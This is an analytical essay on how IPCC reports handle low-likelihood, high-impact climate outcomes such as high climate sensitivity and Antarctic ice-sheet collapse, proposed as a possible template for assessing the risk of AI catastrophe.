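# Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes in climate assessment as a template for AI catastrophe

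## How climate assessments state what they know, and where their usual ranges stop

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses, for governments, what scientists know about climate change, its effects and the possible responses to it. Its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), published between 2021 and 2023, covers some outcomes that its authors could not dismiss but could not give reliable odds for, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or warming far above the expected range. The IPCC calls these low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, meaning that their probability is low or not well known and their effects could be very large. It handles them differently from its other findings.

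### The panel and its reports

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments (IPCC, 2024), which elect the scientists who lead it. Volunteer researchers write the reports. Each assessment cycle lasts five to seven years; six are complete, and a seventh began in July 2023. The work is divided among three working groups (*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, 2024). Working Group I assesses the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and ways of adapting to them, and Working Group III ways of cutting emissions. Working Group I covers ice sheets, ocean currents and the upper limits of warming.

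Each group writes a very long main report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors answer every comment in writing. Under the procedure in IPCC (2024), governments then meet in plenary to approve the summary line by line and accept the main report. IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the scientists who write the report and the governments that will use it. So when a summary contains the phrase "cannot be ruled out", scientists drafted those words and government delegates agreed to them. That gives the phrase unusual authority, but it also means that people with a stake in the wording approved it.

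### Likelihood and confidence

AR6 follows rules that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) wrote for the previous assessment in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The rules give authors two ways to express how sure they are. One is a likelihood scale that matches ordinary words to ranges of probability. Authors may call an outcome "likely" if they put its probability at 66% or more, "very likely" at 90% or more and "virtually certain" at 99% or more. They may call it "unlikely" at 33% or less, "very unlikely" at 10% or less and "exceptionally unlikely" at 1% or less. An outcome with a probability between 33% and 66% is "about as likely as not".

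The likelihood bands overlap on purpose, so anything very likely is also likely, and their edges are fuzzy. "About as likely as not" states a probability, and authors may not use it to express a lack of knowledge.

*Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), from AR6's physical science volume, judges it likely that at least one large explosive volcanic eruption will occur during the 21st century. This use of "likely" is backed by a long record of similar events, since reconstructions covering 2,500 years show an average of two per century. If eruptions come at random, that rate implies a chance of 1 − e⁻², or about 86%, of at least one in any given hundred years, which falls within the band for "likely" and a little short of "very likely".

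Confidence, the other scale, is a judgement about the evidence for a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings, without a set formula, into one of five levels from very low to very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow the same pair of ratings to lead to different levels, but ask authors to write down their reasoning so that readers can trace it. In a typical case from AR6, Allan and colleagues have low confidence in any long-term trend in the frequency of tropical cyclones of all strengths, and note that limited data hinder the detection of past trends worldwide.

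This does not mean that cyclones have probably not become more frequent. IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the same volume, warns that low confidence in a finding does not necessarily mean high confidence in its opposite. Low confidence also does not imply distrust of the finding, which remains the best conclusion that current knowledge allows.

This is because the probabilities of an outcome and its alternatives must add up to 100%, so calling an outcome likely means calling its alternatives unlikely. Confidence levels don't have to add up to anything. Where records are poor, authors can have low confidence that cyclones have become more frequent and low confidence that they have not. Allen, Barros and colleagues (2012) summarized an earlier IPCC report on extreme events in *Summary for Policymakers*. They had low confidence even in the direction of change in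 floods at the global scale, partly because river gauges cover too few places and years. They wrote that low confidence in a change "neither implies nor excludes" it.

The IPCC did not always distinguish confidence from probability. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* recounts that Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider's guidance for the 2001 assessment tied each level of confidence to a range of probability. Very low confidence meant 0 to 5%, so very low confidence in a claim implied near-certainty that the claim was false. Mastrandrea and colleagues ruled out this interpretation in 2010 by telling authors that confidence is not a probability.

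Their note also limits when authors may state a likelihood. It sets out six levels of knowledge. At the lowest, the processes governing a quantity are poorly understood, and authors describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level. At the next three levels, authors know only the direction of a change, its order of magnitude, or a range. For a range, they add a likelihood if they can and otherwise give only a confidence level. At the top two levels, they can support a probability or a complete probability distribution, and their confidence should be high or very high. In AR6 too, a likelihood term implies high or very high confidence unless the authors indicate otherwise.

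This is sensible discipline for most findings, and Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a full distribution to any word on the scale when there is enough information to give one. But for a rare disaster, thinner evidence puts a finding lower on the ladder, so readers learn less about its probability, however bad the event would be. The note's drafters seem to have recognized this difficulty. They point out that risk depends on consequence as well as probability, and they encourage authors to report on the extremes of a distribution, quantitatively if possible and qualitatively if not. They also reserve findings of low and very low confidence for "areas of major concern", so when an IPCC report includes a low-confidence statement, its authors should have had a reason to think the subject too important to leave out.

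### Deep uncertainty and emissions scenarios

Neither scale works for some questions. The IPCC uses the term deep uncertainty when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to attach to its key quantities, or how to value the possible outcomes. AR6's usual example is long-term sea level rise, because specialists dispute some of the processes by which ice sheets could break up.

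The IPCC concedes that its framework has no way to mark deep uncertainty. This is a defect because "low confidence" can mean either that data are scarce about a process everyone models in the same way or that experts disagree about which model is right. More measurements would probably fix the shortage of data, but they might do little to settle the disagreement, at least before a decision has to be made. Deep uncertainty also makes it hard to apply the textbook formula in which risk is probability multiplied by consequence, since one of the factors is missing or contested. The IPCC has therefore adopted a wider definition of risk, which keeps the formula as a special case and allows for probabilities and consequences that are imprecise or unknown.

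The largest unknown in any climate projection is what people will do, which the IPCC handles separately, with emissions scenarios. Each scenario is a possible future course of greenhouse gas emissions, land use and air pollution that researchers feed into climate models. AR6 uses five. In the very high scenario, carbon dioxide emissions roughly double by 2050; in the intermediate one, they stay near current levels until the middle of the century; in the two lowest, they fall to net zero around 2050 or later. For the last two decades of this century, Allan and colleagues give very likely ranges of warming above 1850–1900 levels of 1.0 to 1.8°C under the very low scenario, 2.1 to 3.5°C under the intermediate one and 3.3 to 5.7°C under the very high one.

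Each of those ranges is conditional. It gives the probability of a certain warming if emissions follow that course, and it is silent on whether they will. To obtain a plain forecast one would need a weighted sum,

P(warming) = Σ P(warming | scenario) × P(scenario),

and the IPCC supplies only the first factor in each product. AR6 does not assess the likelihood of its scenarios. The five do not cover every possible future either, so there is no set of weights for them that would have to add up to one.

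The omission of probabilities is deliberate and contested. When the IPCC published a new family of scenarios in 2000, the team that wrote them was pressed to assign probabilities, or at least to name a most likely case, and refused. They argued that technology and society are too uncertain, and that people react to forecasts, so a published probability of high emissions could help bring about the policies that prove it wrong. This argument has merit, but the refusal leaves a problem. An engineer deciding the height of a sea wall has to weight the scenarios somehow, and without published probabilities will do so privately, with less expertise and no review.

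### What a range leaves outside: climate sensitivity

Even with emissions fixed, the climate's response is uncertain. The usual summary of that uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. AR6 gives a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C and no best estimate.

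These ranges are judgements based on the spread of the climate models, the physics of individual processes, the instrumental record and evidence from past climates. The latest generation of models spans a wider range of sensitivities than 2 to 5°C and runs hotter on average than the assessed best estimate, which Allan and colleagues trace to a stronger amplifying effect from clouds. The assessed range is narrower because of the weight given to the other evidence.

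A very likely range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, which leaves up to 10% to be shared between the two ends. If that remainder were split evenly, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C would be as much as one in twenty, but the split may not be even. The range extends 1°C below the best estimate and 2°C above it, but this asymmetry does not show how the remaining probability is divided or how far beyond 5°C the upper part extends. The likely range leaves out up to about a third of the probability, so someone who plans only for 2.5 to 4°C ignores that much, perhaps without noticing.

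The two ends of the very likely range also differ in confidence, which AR6 rates as high for the lower limit of 2°C but only medium for the upper limit of 5°C. The evidence against a mild response is therefore stronger than the evidence against a severe one. Since a likelihood word normally implies high confidence, AR6 had to flag the upper limit as an exception, and this is the end of the range where the damage would be greatest.

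The IPCC illustrates the concept of "low-likelihood outcomes" with climate sensitivities outside 2 to 5°C. Such outcomes can still have a probability of several per cent, well above the 1% or less that the IPCC calls "exceptionally unlikely". The warming ranges for each emissions scenario, such as 3.3 to 5.7°C under very high emissions, also leave up to a tenth of the probability outside the range. Scientists know enough about these quantities to give a range. For an event such as the collapse of an ice sheet, where experts dispute the model itself, there may be no agreed probability distribution in which to place the event.

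### The question for AI

AI catastrophe means harm from AI on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. People who write about it usually state its chance as a point probability, a single number such as 5%. Others can compare that number with their own, and a government can weigh it against the cost of a precaution. Under the IPCC's approach, however, a probability belongs with findings held with high confidence, and AI catastrophe has no record comparable to the 2,500 years of data on volcanic eruptions. It looks more like the case of the ice sheets, where scientists disagree about which model is right. For such cases, the IPCC has a rule for including an outcome that no one can exclude. It then describes how the outcome might come about and what would follow, and keeps this description separate from the main projections. Could that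 method describe AI catastrophe without a point probability, and would the people who have to act on the description be better or worse off without one?

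## The rule for including an outcome that cannot be ruled out

The IPCC reports some outcomes even though it cannot give them a reliable probability, because the most likely outcome need not carry the most risk. Rowan Sutton, a climate scientist at the University of Reading and a lead author of the previous assessment, made this argument to Working Group I as it was starting work on AR6.

### Likelihood times impact

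Sutton (2018), in *ESD Ideas*, objected that earlier reports had concentrated overwhelmingly on likely ranges. When the reports covered more extreme values at all, they gave only a likelihood, such as "very unlikely", which policymakers would naturally take as advice to ignore the possibility. Sutton thought this was bad advice because policymakers have to manage risk, and under the textbook formula an unlikely outcome can be a large risk if its impact is large enough. Sutton (2019), in *Climate science needs to take risk assessment much more seriously*, gave the example of fire insurance. Most people who buy it do not expect their house to burn down, but they would lose a great deal if it did.

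Climate sensitivity shows how the multiplication works. Suppose it can take only five values, with the chances in the table below, which are invented but fit AR6's likely and very likely ranges. The table compares two cases, one where damage doubles with each further degree of sensitivity and one where it triples. Damage is in arbitrary units, starting from 1 at a sensitivity of 2°C.

| Climate sensitivity | Chance | Damage, doubling | Chance × damage | Damage, tripling | Chance × damage |
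|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 15% | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 3°C | 50% | 2 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4°C | 20% | 4 | 0.80 | 9 | 1.80 |
| 5°C | 10% | 8 | 0.80 | 27 | 2.70 |
| 6°C | 5% | 16 | 0.80 | 81 | 4.05 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.55 | | 10.20 |

If damage triples with each degree, the largest risk is at 6°C, the least likely value, which accounts for about 40% of the total risk. If damage only doubles, the largest risk is at 3°C, the most likely value, although 6°C still accounts for more than a fifth of the total. Risk is higher at 6°C than at 3°C if damage grows by a larger factor than likelihood shrinks. Between those two values, likelihood shrinks tenfold, while damage grows 8-fold if it doubles with each degree and 27-fold if it triples. In Sutton's diagram, damage rises exponentially and risk peaks at high sensitivity, but according to its caption, the shape of the risk curve depends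 on assumptions about likelihood and damage at that end. The argument therefore shows only that the largest risk may lie far from the most likely outcome.

The same arithmetic shows how unlikely an outcome must be before it can be left out. In the tripling case, the risk at 6°C is lower than the risk at 3°C only if the chance of 6°C is under about 1.9%. Anyone who wants to disregard 6°C on that ground has to show that its chance is that small, not just that nobody has shown it to be large. This is probably the best justification for reporting what "cannot be ruled out", since it doesn't require a precise probability, only a judgment about whether the evidence can show that the probability is low enough to ignore.

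Sutton doubted that precise probabilities would ever be available. Forecasters can trust a probability if they have made the same kind of forecast often enough to check their record, as with the weather, or if they can quantify every source of uncertainty. Sutton argued that neither condition holds for climate change more than about a decade ahead, because it is a unique experiment and all the models lack some of the relevant processes. But he thought that for extreme events in today's climate, it matters greatly to an emergency planner whether the chance is 1 in 20, 1 in 200 or 1 in 200,000, and that scientists have a better prospect of finding out. On this view, planners would want a good number, and the reason for withholding one is that nobody can produce it.

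### From a proposed test to AR6's definition

Sutton proposed that Working Group I describe a modest number of "physically plausible high-impact scenarios". Each would be a physically based account of how some aspect of the climate could change, consistent with all the available evidence, with impacts substantially greater than those implied by the likely range. Authors would assess the likelihood of the scenario and its impact separately, and give a level of confidence for each. He suggested choosing scenarios that authors judged very unlikely (a probability of 0 to 10%), and saw little point in being more exact under deep uncertainty. One of his three examples, the partial collapse of the Antarctic ice sheet's marine-based sectors, does not keep strictly to this band, because it is rated "unlikely", which allows a probability of up to 33%.

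AR6 adopted the idea but not the test. Its definition of a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome took its final form on 6 August 2021, the last day of the session at which governments approved the summary. IPCC's *Changes to the Underlying Scientific-Technical Assessment* (2021) lists the edits that brought the main report into line with that summary, including a complete replacement of the definition in the opening chapter. Almost every clause of the new definition involves a choice.

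The definition applies to "outcomes/events", so it covers both a condition of the climate, such as a very high sensitivity, and something that happens at a particular time, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

The probability of the outcome must be "low or not well known", and the definition gives deep uncertainty as an example of the latter. The opening chapter's draft had only "low". The IPCC's *Technical Summary* (2021), a longer and more technical digest of the same volume, already had the broader phrase in the draft that went to governments. The drafts therefore contained two definitions, and the session settled on the broader one.

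In the final version, the potential impacts on society and ecosystems "could be high", whereas in the chapter's draft they "are high". This makes the final version more tentative about impact as well as probability. It has no threshold, in deaths, money or area affected, at which an impact becomes high.

The definition's second sentence gives the rule for inclusion. To inform risk assessment and decisions, authors consider such outcomes if they have "very large consequences and may therefore constitute material risks". This condition is stricter than "could be high", so authors could leave out an outcome that belongs to the category. A final clause adds that the consequences need not represent the most likely outcome, which is Sutton's argument in brief.

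The definition does not include Sutton's requirements about evidence. An outcome does not need to have a physical mechanism, be consistent with observations, or reach a minimum probability. On its own, the definition would cover many outcomes that no climate scientist would put in a report.

### What AR6 included

AR6's opening chapter divides these outcomes into two types. Low-likelihood, high-warming scenarios describe the climate if sensitivity turns out to be very high. Low-likelihood, high-impact events are unlikely but would do great harm to society or ecosystems.

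To illustrate why low-likelihood, high-warming outcomes matter, the IPCC compared the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of assessed warming under each emissions scenario with earlier judgements of the danger to threatened ecosystems and of how unevenly the damage would fall. Even with intermediate emissions, high climate sensitivity leads to high levels of additional risk. A government could therefore cut emissions to an intermediate level and still face the kind of damage it associates with much higher emissions.

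The approved summary by Allan and colleagues gives four examples of outcomes that "cannot be ruled out": ice sheet collapse, abrupt changes in ocean circulation, some combinations of extreme events, and warming substantially above the very likely range. In 2023 Sutton and eight other researchers proposed a classification with four kinds of high-impact, low-likelihood outcome, which overlaps with AR6's treatment but goes further.

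| Kind of outcome in the 2023 classification | Examples | Nearest equivalent in AR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather beyond the extremes that scientists usually study | Record-shattering heat; several hazards at once; a rapid swing from drought to flood | Combinations of extreme events, in the summary's list |
| Global change above the likely range | High climate sensitivity; an unusually strong response of rainfall to warming | High-warming scenarios |
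| Crossing a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system reorganises | Ice sheet instability; a major shift in ocean circulation | High-impact events |
| Unexpected human action | A surge in emissions from one sector; an attempt by one group to engineer the climate | Neither type, though AR6 mentions nuclear war as a possible "surprise" |

The main addition in the 2023 classification is human action. AR6 handles emissions through scenarios without assigning them probabilities, so a sudden change in human behaviour has no obvious place among its low-likelihood outcomes, which mostly concern the physical climate. The 2023 classification also makes it easier to see which probabilities can be estimated. With very large sets of model runs, researchers can sometimes estimate how often several extremes will coincide at a given level of warming, but for some tipping points the uncertainty may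 be too deep for any robust estimate.

The same researchers argued that no single worst-case scenario would serve everyone. Whether an outcome has "very large consequences" depends partly on who would bear them. A coastal planner in western Europe has to worry about both the West Antarctic ice sheet and the Atlantic circulation, since the failure of either would raise the local sea level. An inland farmer might hardly notice the loss of the ice sheet but could suffer badly from the cooling and drying if the circulation failed.

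### Whether the rule admits anything

Very little about the future can be ruled out with certainty. If that were enough to justify including an outcome, an assessment could include any disaster someone could imagine, and critics could fairly say that the phrase "cannot be ruled out" alarms readers without informing them.

In practice, AR6's main examples met a stricter standard. Scientists could describe a process that might produce the outcome, its effects would be very large, and the evidence was too weak to exclude it. For example, according to the approved text in IPCC's list of edits, a sea level rise far above the likely range "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes". This gives a source of doubt that specialists can investigate. A high climate sensitivity also has a known possible cause, since clouds might amplify warming more strongly than the best estimate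 assumes.

Sutton's requirement that an outcome have a physical basis excludes more than the requirement that it be consistent with the evidence. Where data are scarce, a carefully invented story can be consistent with all of them. But a proposed mechanism involving ice and water has to obey the conservation of mass and energy, and it can be compared with warm periods in the record of past climates. AI risk may have no such laws, and the field would then need another way to exclude invented stories.

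AR6 considers at least one dramatic possibility and gives it little support. Some scientists had suggested that greenhouse gases could tip the whole planet into a permanently hot state. AR6 reports this concern but finds no evidence of such a response at the global scale in projections for the next century, in which temperature rises almost in proportion to cumulative emissions. Although the hypothesis had been published and included a mechanism, AR6 did not treat it the same way as the collapse of an ice sheet.

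This is somewhat reassuring, but the same models may lack important processes, which is why AR6 did not rely on models alone to exclude high sea level rise. AR6 seems to have treated the two cases differently because researchers had more specific evidence about ice sheets. That judgement may well be right, but the definition gives readers no way to check it.

Requiring a mechanism also has a drawback, because it excludes true surprises. AR6 cites the ozone hole, whose discovery surprised scientists even though they already knew some of the relevant chemistry. A rule requiring a worked-out mechanism would probably have kept it out of any assessment written before its discovery. The drawback seems acceptable, since without a mechanism authors would have no basis for including one imagined disaster over another. But it means nobody should treat a list of low-likelihood outcomes as complete.

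The filter becomes more important as the supposed harm grows. If an outcome would cause a million units of damage on the scale of the earlier table, a chance of 1 in 100,000 would give it a risk of 10, roughly equal to the total in the tripling case. Nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million for an event without precedent, so multiplying chance by damage would justify including almost any outcome that is bad enough. For the very worst outcomes, the decision therefore has to rest almost entirely on evidence of a mechanism.

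Sutton expected a related complaint, that naming high-impact scenarios is scaremongering. He thought fear of this charge was one reason earlier reports had kept so closely to the likely range. He called the concern misguided, because policymakers need to know about such scenarios and Working Group I has the expertise to assess them. That is a good reason to report an outcome that has passed a serious test, but it doesn't help in deciding which outcomes pass.

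### A name that implies a probability

The phrase "low or not well known" in AR6's definition combines two different conditions. Someone who calls a probability low is making a claim about the world that could be wrong, while someone who calls it not well known is admitting that they can't make such a claim. Suppose experts agree that one disaster has a 1% chance of happening, but their estimates for another range from 1% to 40%. Both would meet the definition and be called "low-likelihood", although some of the experts think the second is nearly as likely as not. The definition encourages this confusion by allowing for unknown probabilities in its first sentence, then referring to all the outcomes as "such low-likelihood outcomes" in its second.

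Outcomes with a well-established low probability and outcomes with a poorly known probability can reasonably be grouped together, because authors have much the same job in both cases. They describe what would happen and explain why they have not dismissed it. But the difference matters considerably to a reader who has to act. A well-established 1% can go straight into a calculation like an insurer's. With a range of 1% to 40%, it may be better to pay for research that would narrow the range, or to choose a plan that works tolerably well at either end.

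In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), an international body that coordinates climate research, held a three-day workshop in Paris on high-impact events and tipping points. Participants discussed whether four definitions from AR6's glossary, including the one for low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, had caused confusion or disagreement. WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) records their consensus that "low likelihood" wrongly suggests that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low.

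They instead proposed the name "high impact potential" events for events whose probability is not well known but whose impacts "would be severely consequential" on a large scale. They wanted wording that implied no probability, and debated "possible" and "plausible" before choosing "potential". They put "high impact" first so that readers would take "potential" to describe the event and not its impact. This probably does not work, because "high impact potential" can easily mean a potential for high impact. The workshop's alternative, "potential events with high impacts", is clumsier but harder to misread.

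The new definition also changes which outcomes qualify. Without the word "low", an outcome with a well-established probability of 1% would no longer count, however severe its effects. A climate sensitivity above 5°C becomes a borderline case because AR6 limits its probability. The definition is also firmer about impact, replacing "could be" with "would be". Participants wanted to concentrate on events whose likelihood is uncertain but whose impact would, with some certainty, be high. This focus is reasonable provided that scientists know more about the consequences than about the odds.

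Participants did not decide whether to describe the scale of the impacts as "regional to global" or "large", but they agreed that the wording should exclude local disasters that the IPCC already treats as extreme events. That exclusion would probably narrow the first kind of outcome in the 2023 classification. They wanted to include slow changes, such as the thawing of permafrost, as well as sudden ones. Like the AR6 definition, the proposed one does not require a mechanism, so the objection that the rule could admit anything applies equally to it.

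These proposals are not IPCC policy. WCRP and IPCC attach a disclaimer that the proceedings reflect only the participants' views and that the IPCC has neither reviewed nor endorsed them. The organisers meant the proposals as preliminary recommendations for the Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), whose authors first met in Paris the following week.

Working Group I's part of AR7 is to include the IPCC's first chapter devoted to low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. The chapter, Chapter 8, will also cover abrupt changes and tipping points, and its title still contains the phrase "low-likelihood high impact events".

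The publication date is uncertain. Governments agreed on the outlines of the three AR7 reports at the IPCC's 62nd session but not on a delivery date, according to IISD's *IPCC Agrees Working Group Report Outlines, No Decision on Delivery Timeline*. IISD's *IPCC 63 Reveals Entrenched Positions on AR7 Workplan* describes a second failure to settle the schedule at the next session, in October 2025. Working Group I's authors still submitted a preliminary draft of all ten chapters on 6 February 2026, invited informal comments until 2 April, and planned to meet again in Santiago later that month, according to IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). Formal review by experts and governments comes after that stage, so the chapter is still a draft in late 2026, and its authors can adopt the new name, keep the old one or choose another.

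## Ice-sheet collapse: a second tier of projections beside the likely range

AR6 included ice-sheet collapse in its sea-level projections by publishing two ranges for the rise by 2100. The likely range is based on processes that, according to AR6, models could represent. The second, wider range allows for the rapid collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet and has no assigned likelihood. Earlier IPCC reports had first left such a collapse out of the numbers and then mentioned it in a caveat, but neither approach worked well.

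### Two ways an ice sheet could collapse

Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level. Near the coast the ice becomes thin enough to float, and it lifts off the rock at the grounding line. Beyond that line the ice continues as a floating shelf, which presses against the surrounding land and holds back the glaciers behind it, an effect called buttressing. Losing a shelf adds almost nothing to sea level directly because the shelf is already afloat, but the glaciers behind it then flow faster.

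Marine ice-sheet instability can start when warm seawater melts an ice shelf from below. The thinner shelf holds back the ice behind it less strongly, so that ice flows faster across the grounding line, where it begins to float. The ice there thins until more of it floats, which moves the grounding line inland. In much of West Antarctica the bed slopes down inland, so the grounding line retreats into deeper water, where the ice is thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, so the thinning and retreat continue. They can stop where the bed rises again, or where a surviving shelf holds the ice back strongly enough.

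The sea-level chapter of the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Report* (2021) expresses medium confidence in simulations of this process, but low confidence in projections of the melting and shelf break-up that would drive it. In simulations that removed every Antarctic ice shelf and kept them from re-forming, the instability raised sea level by 2 to 10 m in 500 years, mostly in the first century or two. That experiment tests the mechanism and is not a forecast, since the IPCC does not expect widespread loss of shelves before 2100. Researchers disagree about whether the instability has already begun. *Feasibility of ice sheet conservation using seabed anchored curtains* cites work suggesting that glaciers on the Amundsen Sea coast are in its early stages, and other work suggesting that it has not begun there.

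Marine ice-cliff instability would be faster but is more speculative. It begins when an ice shelf disappears, for example because meltwater on its surface runs into cracks and forces them open. The glacier then ends in a bare cliff, which breaks if it is too tall to support its own weight. If the bed deepens inland, the break exposes a taller cliff, which breaks in turn. *Marine ice-cliff instability modeling shows mixed-mode ice-cliff failure* (Crawford, Benn and colleagues, 2021) describes regions with basins more than a kilometre deep, such as West Antarctica, as particularly susceptible.

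Nobody has observed this chain of events from beginning to end. After the Larsen B ice shelf collapsed, Crane Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula retreated in a way that fits the hypothesis. In Greenland, however, steep cliffs commonly turn into short floating tongues instead of collapsing. Theoretical work cited in AR6 suggests that cliffs may fail only if the shelf in front of them breaks up very quickly, which would require an unusual amount of meltwater.

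Researchers also disagree about the geological evidence. According to *Climate model differences contribute deep uncertainty in future Antarctic ice loss*, some think cliff collapse is necessary to explain the high sea levels of past warm periods and the marks that iceberg keels left in deep water off West Antarctica. Others can explain the high sea levels without it, and point out that broken ice piling up in front of a cliff would slow the collapse.

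### Thirty years of leaving it out or adding a caveat

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how each IPCC report dealt with rapid ice loss. Several of these researchers had worked on AR6's sea-level chapter, so the paper is partly an insiders' account.

The first three assessments, published between 1990 and 2001, left rapid ice loss out of their tables of projected sea level. They described a major contribution from West Antarctica within a century as "unlikely" in 1990, gave it a "low" likelihood in 1995 and called it "very unlikely" in 2001. The 1995 assessment did so immediately after acknowledging that a lack of knowledge limited its ability to quantify the risk. It treated an unknown probability as a low one, and AR6's definition of a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome invites the same confusion.

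By 2007, new observations had surprised researchers, and existing ice-sheet models could not account for them. The Fourth Assessment Report, published that year, concluded that the likelihood of faster ice discharge could not be assessed, and so gave neither a best estimate nor a likely range for total sea-level rise. It estimated that faster discharge might add as much as 0.17 m by the end of the century under the highest emissions, but left this amount out of its totals. The summary noted the omission in a table's column heading and stated in the text that larger values could not be excluded. Some observers thought the refusal to give a likely range courageous. Others expected that including only some ice processes would confuse people, and Kopp and colleagues think that some users may indeed have planned with the incomplete range alone.

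The fifth assessment, in 2013, brought back the likely range, which for the highest emissions was 0.49 to 0.95 m by 2100 relative to AR6's baseline period. The report cautioned that the collapse of marine parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level substantially above this range, and stated with medium confidence that the extra rise would not exceed several tenths of a metre. This caveat appeared in the text, in the chapter's table and in the summary's table.

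The IPCC's caveat about Antarctic collapse still had little effect. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used numbers from the 2013 report without an IPCC author on the team to explain them. Four treated the likely range as if it held 90% of the probability, when the IPCC had meant about 66%. Four also made some allowance for Antarctic collapse, but only one gave the caveat as a reason. The sample was small, but the result helped persuade the AR6 team that it had to put the uncertainty in the tables and figures themselves, because those are what people copy.

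Assessors could have added ice-cliff collapse to the main projection. *Evolving understanding of Antarctic ice-sheet physics and ambiguity in probabilistic sea-level projections* (2017) added simulations with the new ice physics to an existing set of projections, and the median sea-level rise during the century under high emissions went from 0.79 to 1.46 m. The ice-cliff modellers then improved their climate simulations, which delayed the breakup of ice shelves in the model, and the version in AR6 gives a median of about 1.0 m. The comparison is rough because the projections differ in other ways too, but a headline figure tied to this one model would have nearly doubled and then lost most of the increase within about four years.

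### Four sets of ice-sheet estimates

No single model computes every contribution to sea-level rise, so AR6 projected each one separately and added them up. Its methods for the expansion of warming water, mountain glaciers and water stored on land caused little argument. For the ice sheets, it used four different sets of estimates.

Two of the estimates came from comparison projects, in which many research groups run their ice-sheet models on the same task. The Ice Sheet Model Intercomparison Project (ISMIP6) gives a median Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise of 0.08 m by 2100 under very high emissions, with a 17th-to-83rd percentile range of 0.03 to 0.14 m. The Linear Antarctic Response Model Intercomparison Project (LARMIP-2) gives a median of 0.15 m and a range of 0.05 to 0.34 m. Much of the difference comes from how strongly each project assumes melting beneath ice shelves responds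 to warmer water. LARMIP-2 applies values typical of the Amundsen Sea, where warm water already reaches the ice, to the whole continent. Halving those values would halve its estimate of the ice lost through faster flow. The IPCC could not tell which project was more realistic and kept both.

The third set came from the one ice-sheet model with cliff collapse, in a version that DeConto and colleagues published in 2021. The fourth came from a structured expert judgement that Bamber and colleagues published in 2019, which used a formal, calibrated method to combine specialists' numerical estimates. The specialists could allow for any process they thought relevant, including ones that no model represents, and they estimated losses from Greenland as well as Antarctica.

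AR6 assigned medium confidence to the two comparison projects, which drew on many models and processes that researchers broadly agree about. It assigned low confidence to the ice-cliff estimates, which depended on a single model of a disputed process. It also assigned low confidence to the expert judgement, because the specialists might have included processes that nobody can quantify well and because no one had examined their reasoning in detail.

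The table gives the results under very high emissions, in metres above the 1995–2014 level. Each entry is a median followed by the 17th-to-83rd percentile range.

| Ice-sheet estimates | Confidence | Antarctica alone, 2100 | Total rise, 2100 | Total rise, 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIP6 and LARMIP-2 combined | Medium | 0.12 (0.03–0.34) | 0.8 (0.6–1.0) | 1.4 (1.0–1.9) |
| Ice-cliff model | Low | 0.34 (0.19–0.53) | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | 3.5 (2.6–4.8) |
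| Expert judgement | Low | 0.21 (0.02–0.56) | 1.0 (0.7–1.6) | 1.8 (1.2–2.9) |

### The probability box

AR6 combined these estimates without weighting them by reliability. It used a probability box, a band that contains all the probability distributions under consideration.

To draw one, start with the cumulative probability of each distribution, meaning the chance it gives that the rise will be no more than a certain amount. At every amount, take the lowest and the highest cumulative probability in the group. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the cumulative distributions, the two edges of the box at a rise of x are

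lower edge = min{F₁(x), F₂(x), …}, upper edge = max{F₁(x), F₂(x), …}.

The same box also gives the lowest and highest sea level at each percentile. For Antarctica under very high emissions, the combined range in the table runs from 0.03 m, the lower of the two projects' 17th percentiles (ISMIP6), to 0.34 m, the higher of their 83rd percentiles (LARMIP-2).

A span built in this way runs from the lowest 17th percentile in the group to the highest 83rd, so it contains the 17th-to-83rd percentile range of every distribution. It therefore holds at least 66% of the probability under each distribution, and also under any weighted mixture of them, because an average of numbers that are all at least 66% is at least 66%. People who disagree about which distribution is right can still agree to call the span "likely" in the IPCC's sense, but they have to assume that the truth lies somewhere among the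 distributions, which the arithmetic does not show.

A hypothetical example shows how a more pessimistic projection affects the box. Suppose research groups A and B each have a distribution for sea-level rise by 2100, and group C then publishes one that projects a greater rise. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every value within a group's limits is equally probable.

| Distribution | Limits | 17th percentile | 83rd percentile | Chance of more than 1 m |
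|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1.0 m | 0.17 m | 0.83 m | 0% |
| B | 0.2 to 1.2 m | 0.37 m | 1.03 m | 20% |
| C | 0.2 to 2.2 m | 0.54 m | 1.86 m | 60% |
| Box of A and B | | 0.17 m (lowest) | 1.03 m (highest) | 0 to 20% |
| Box of A, B and C | | 0.17 m (lowest) | 1.86 m (highest) | 0 to 60% |

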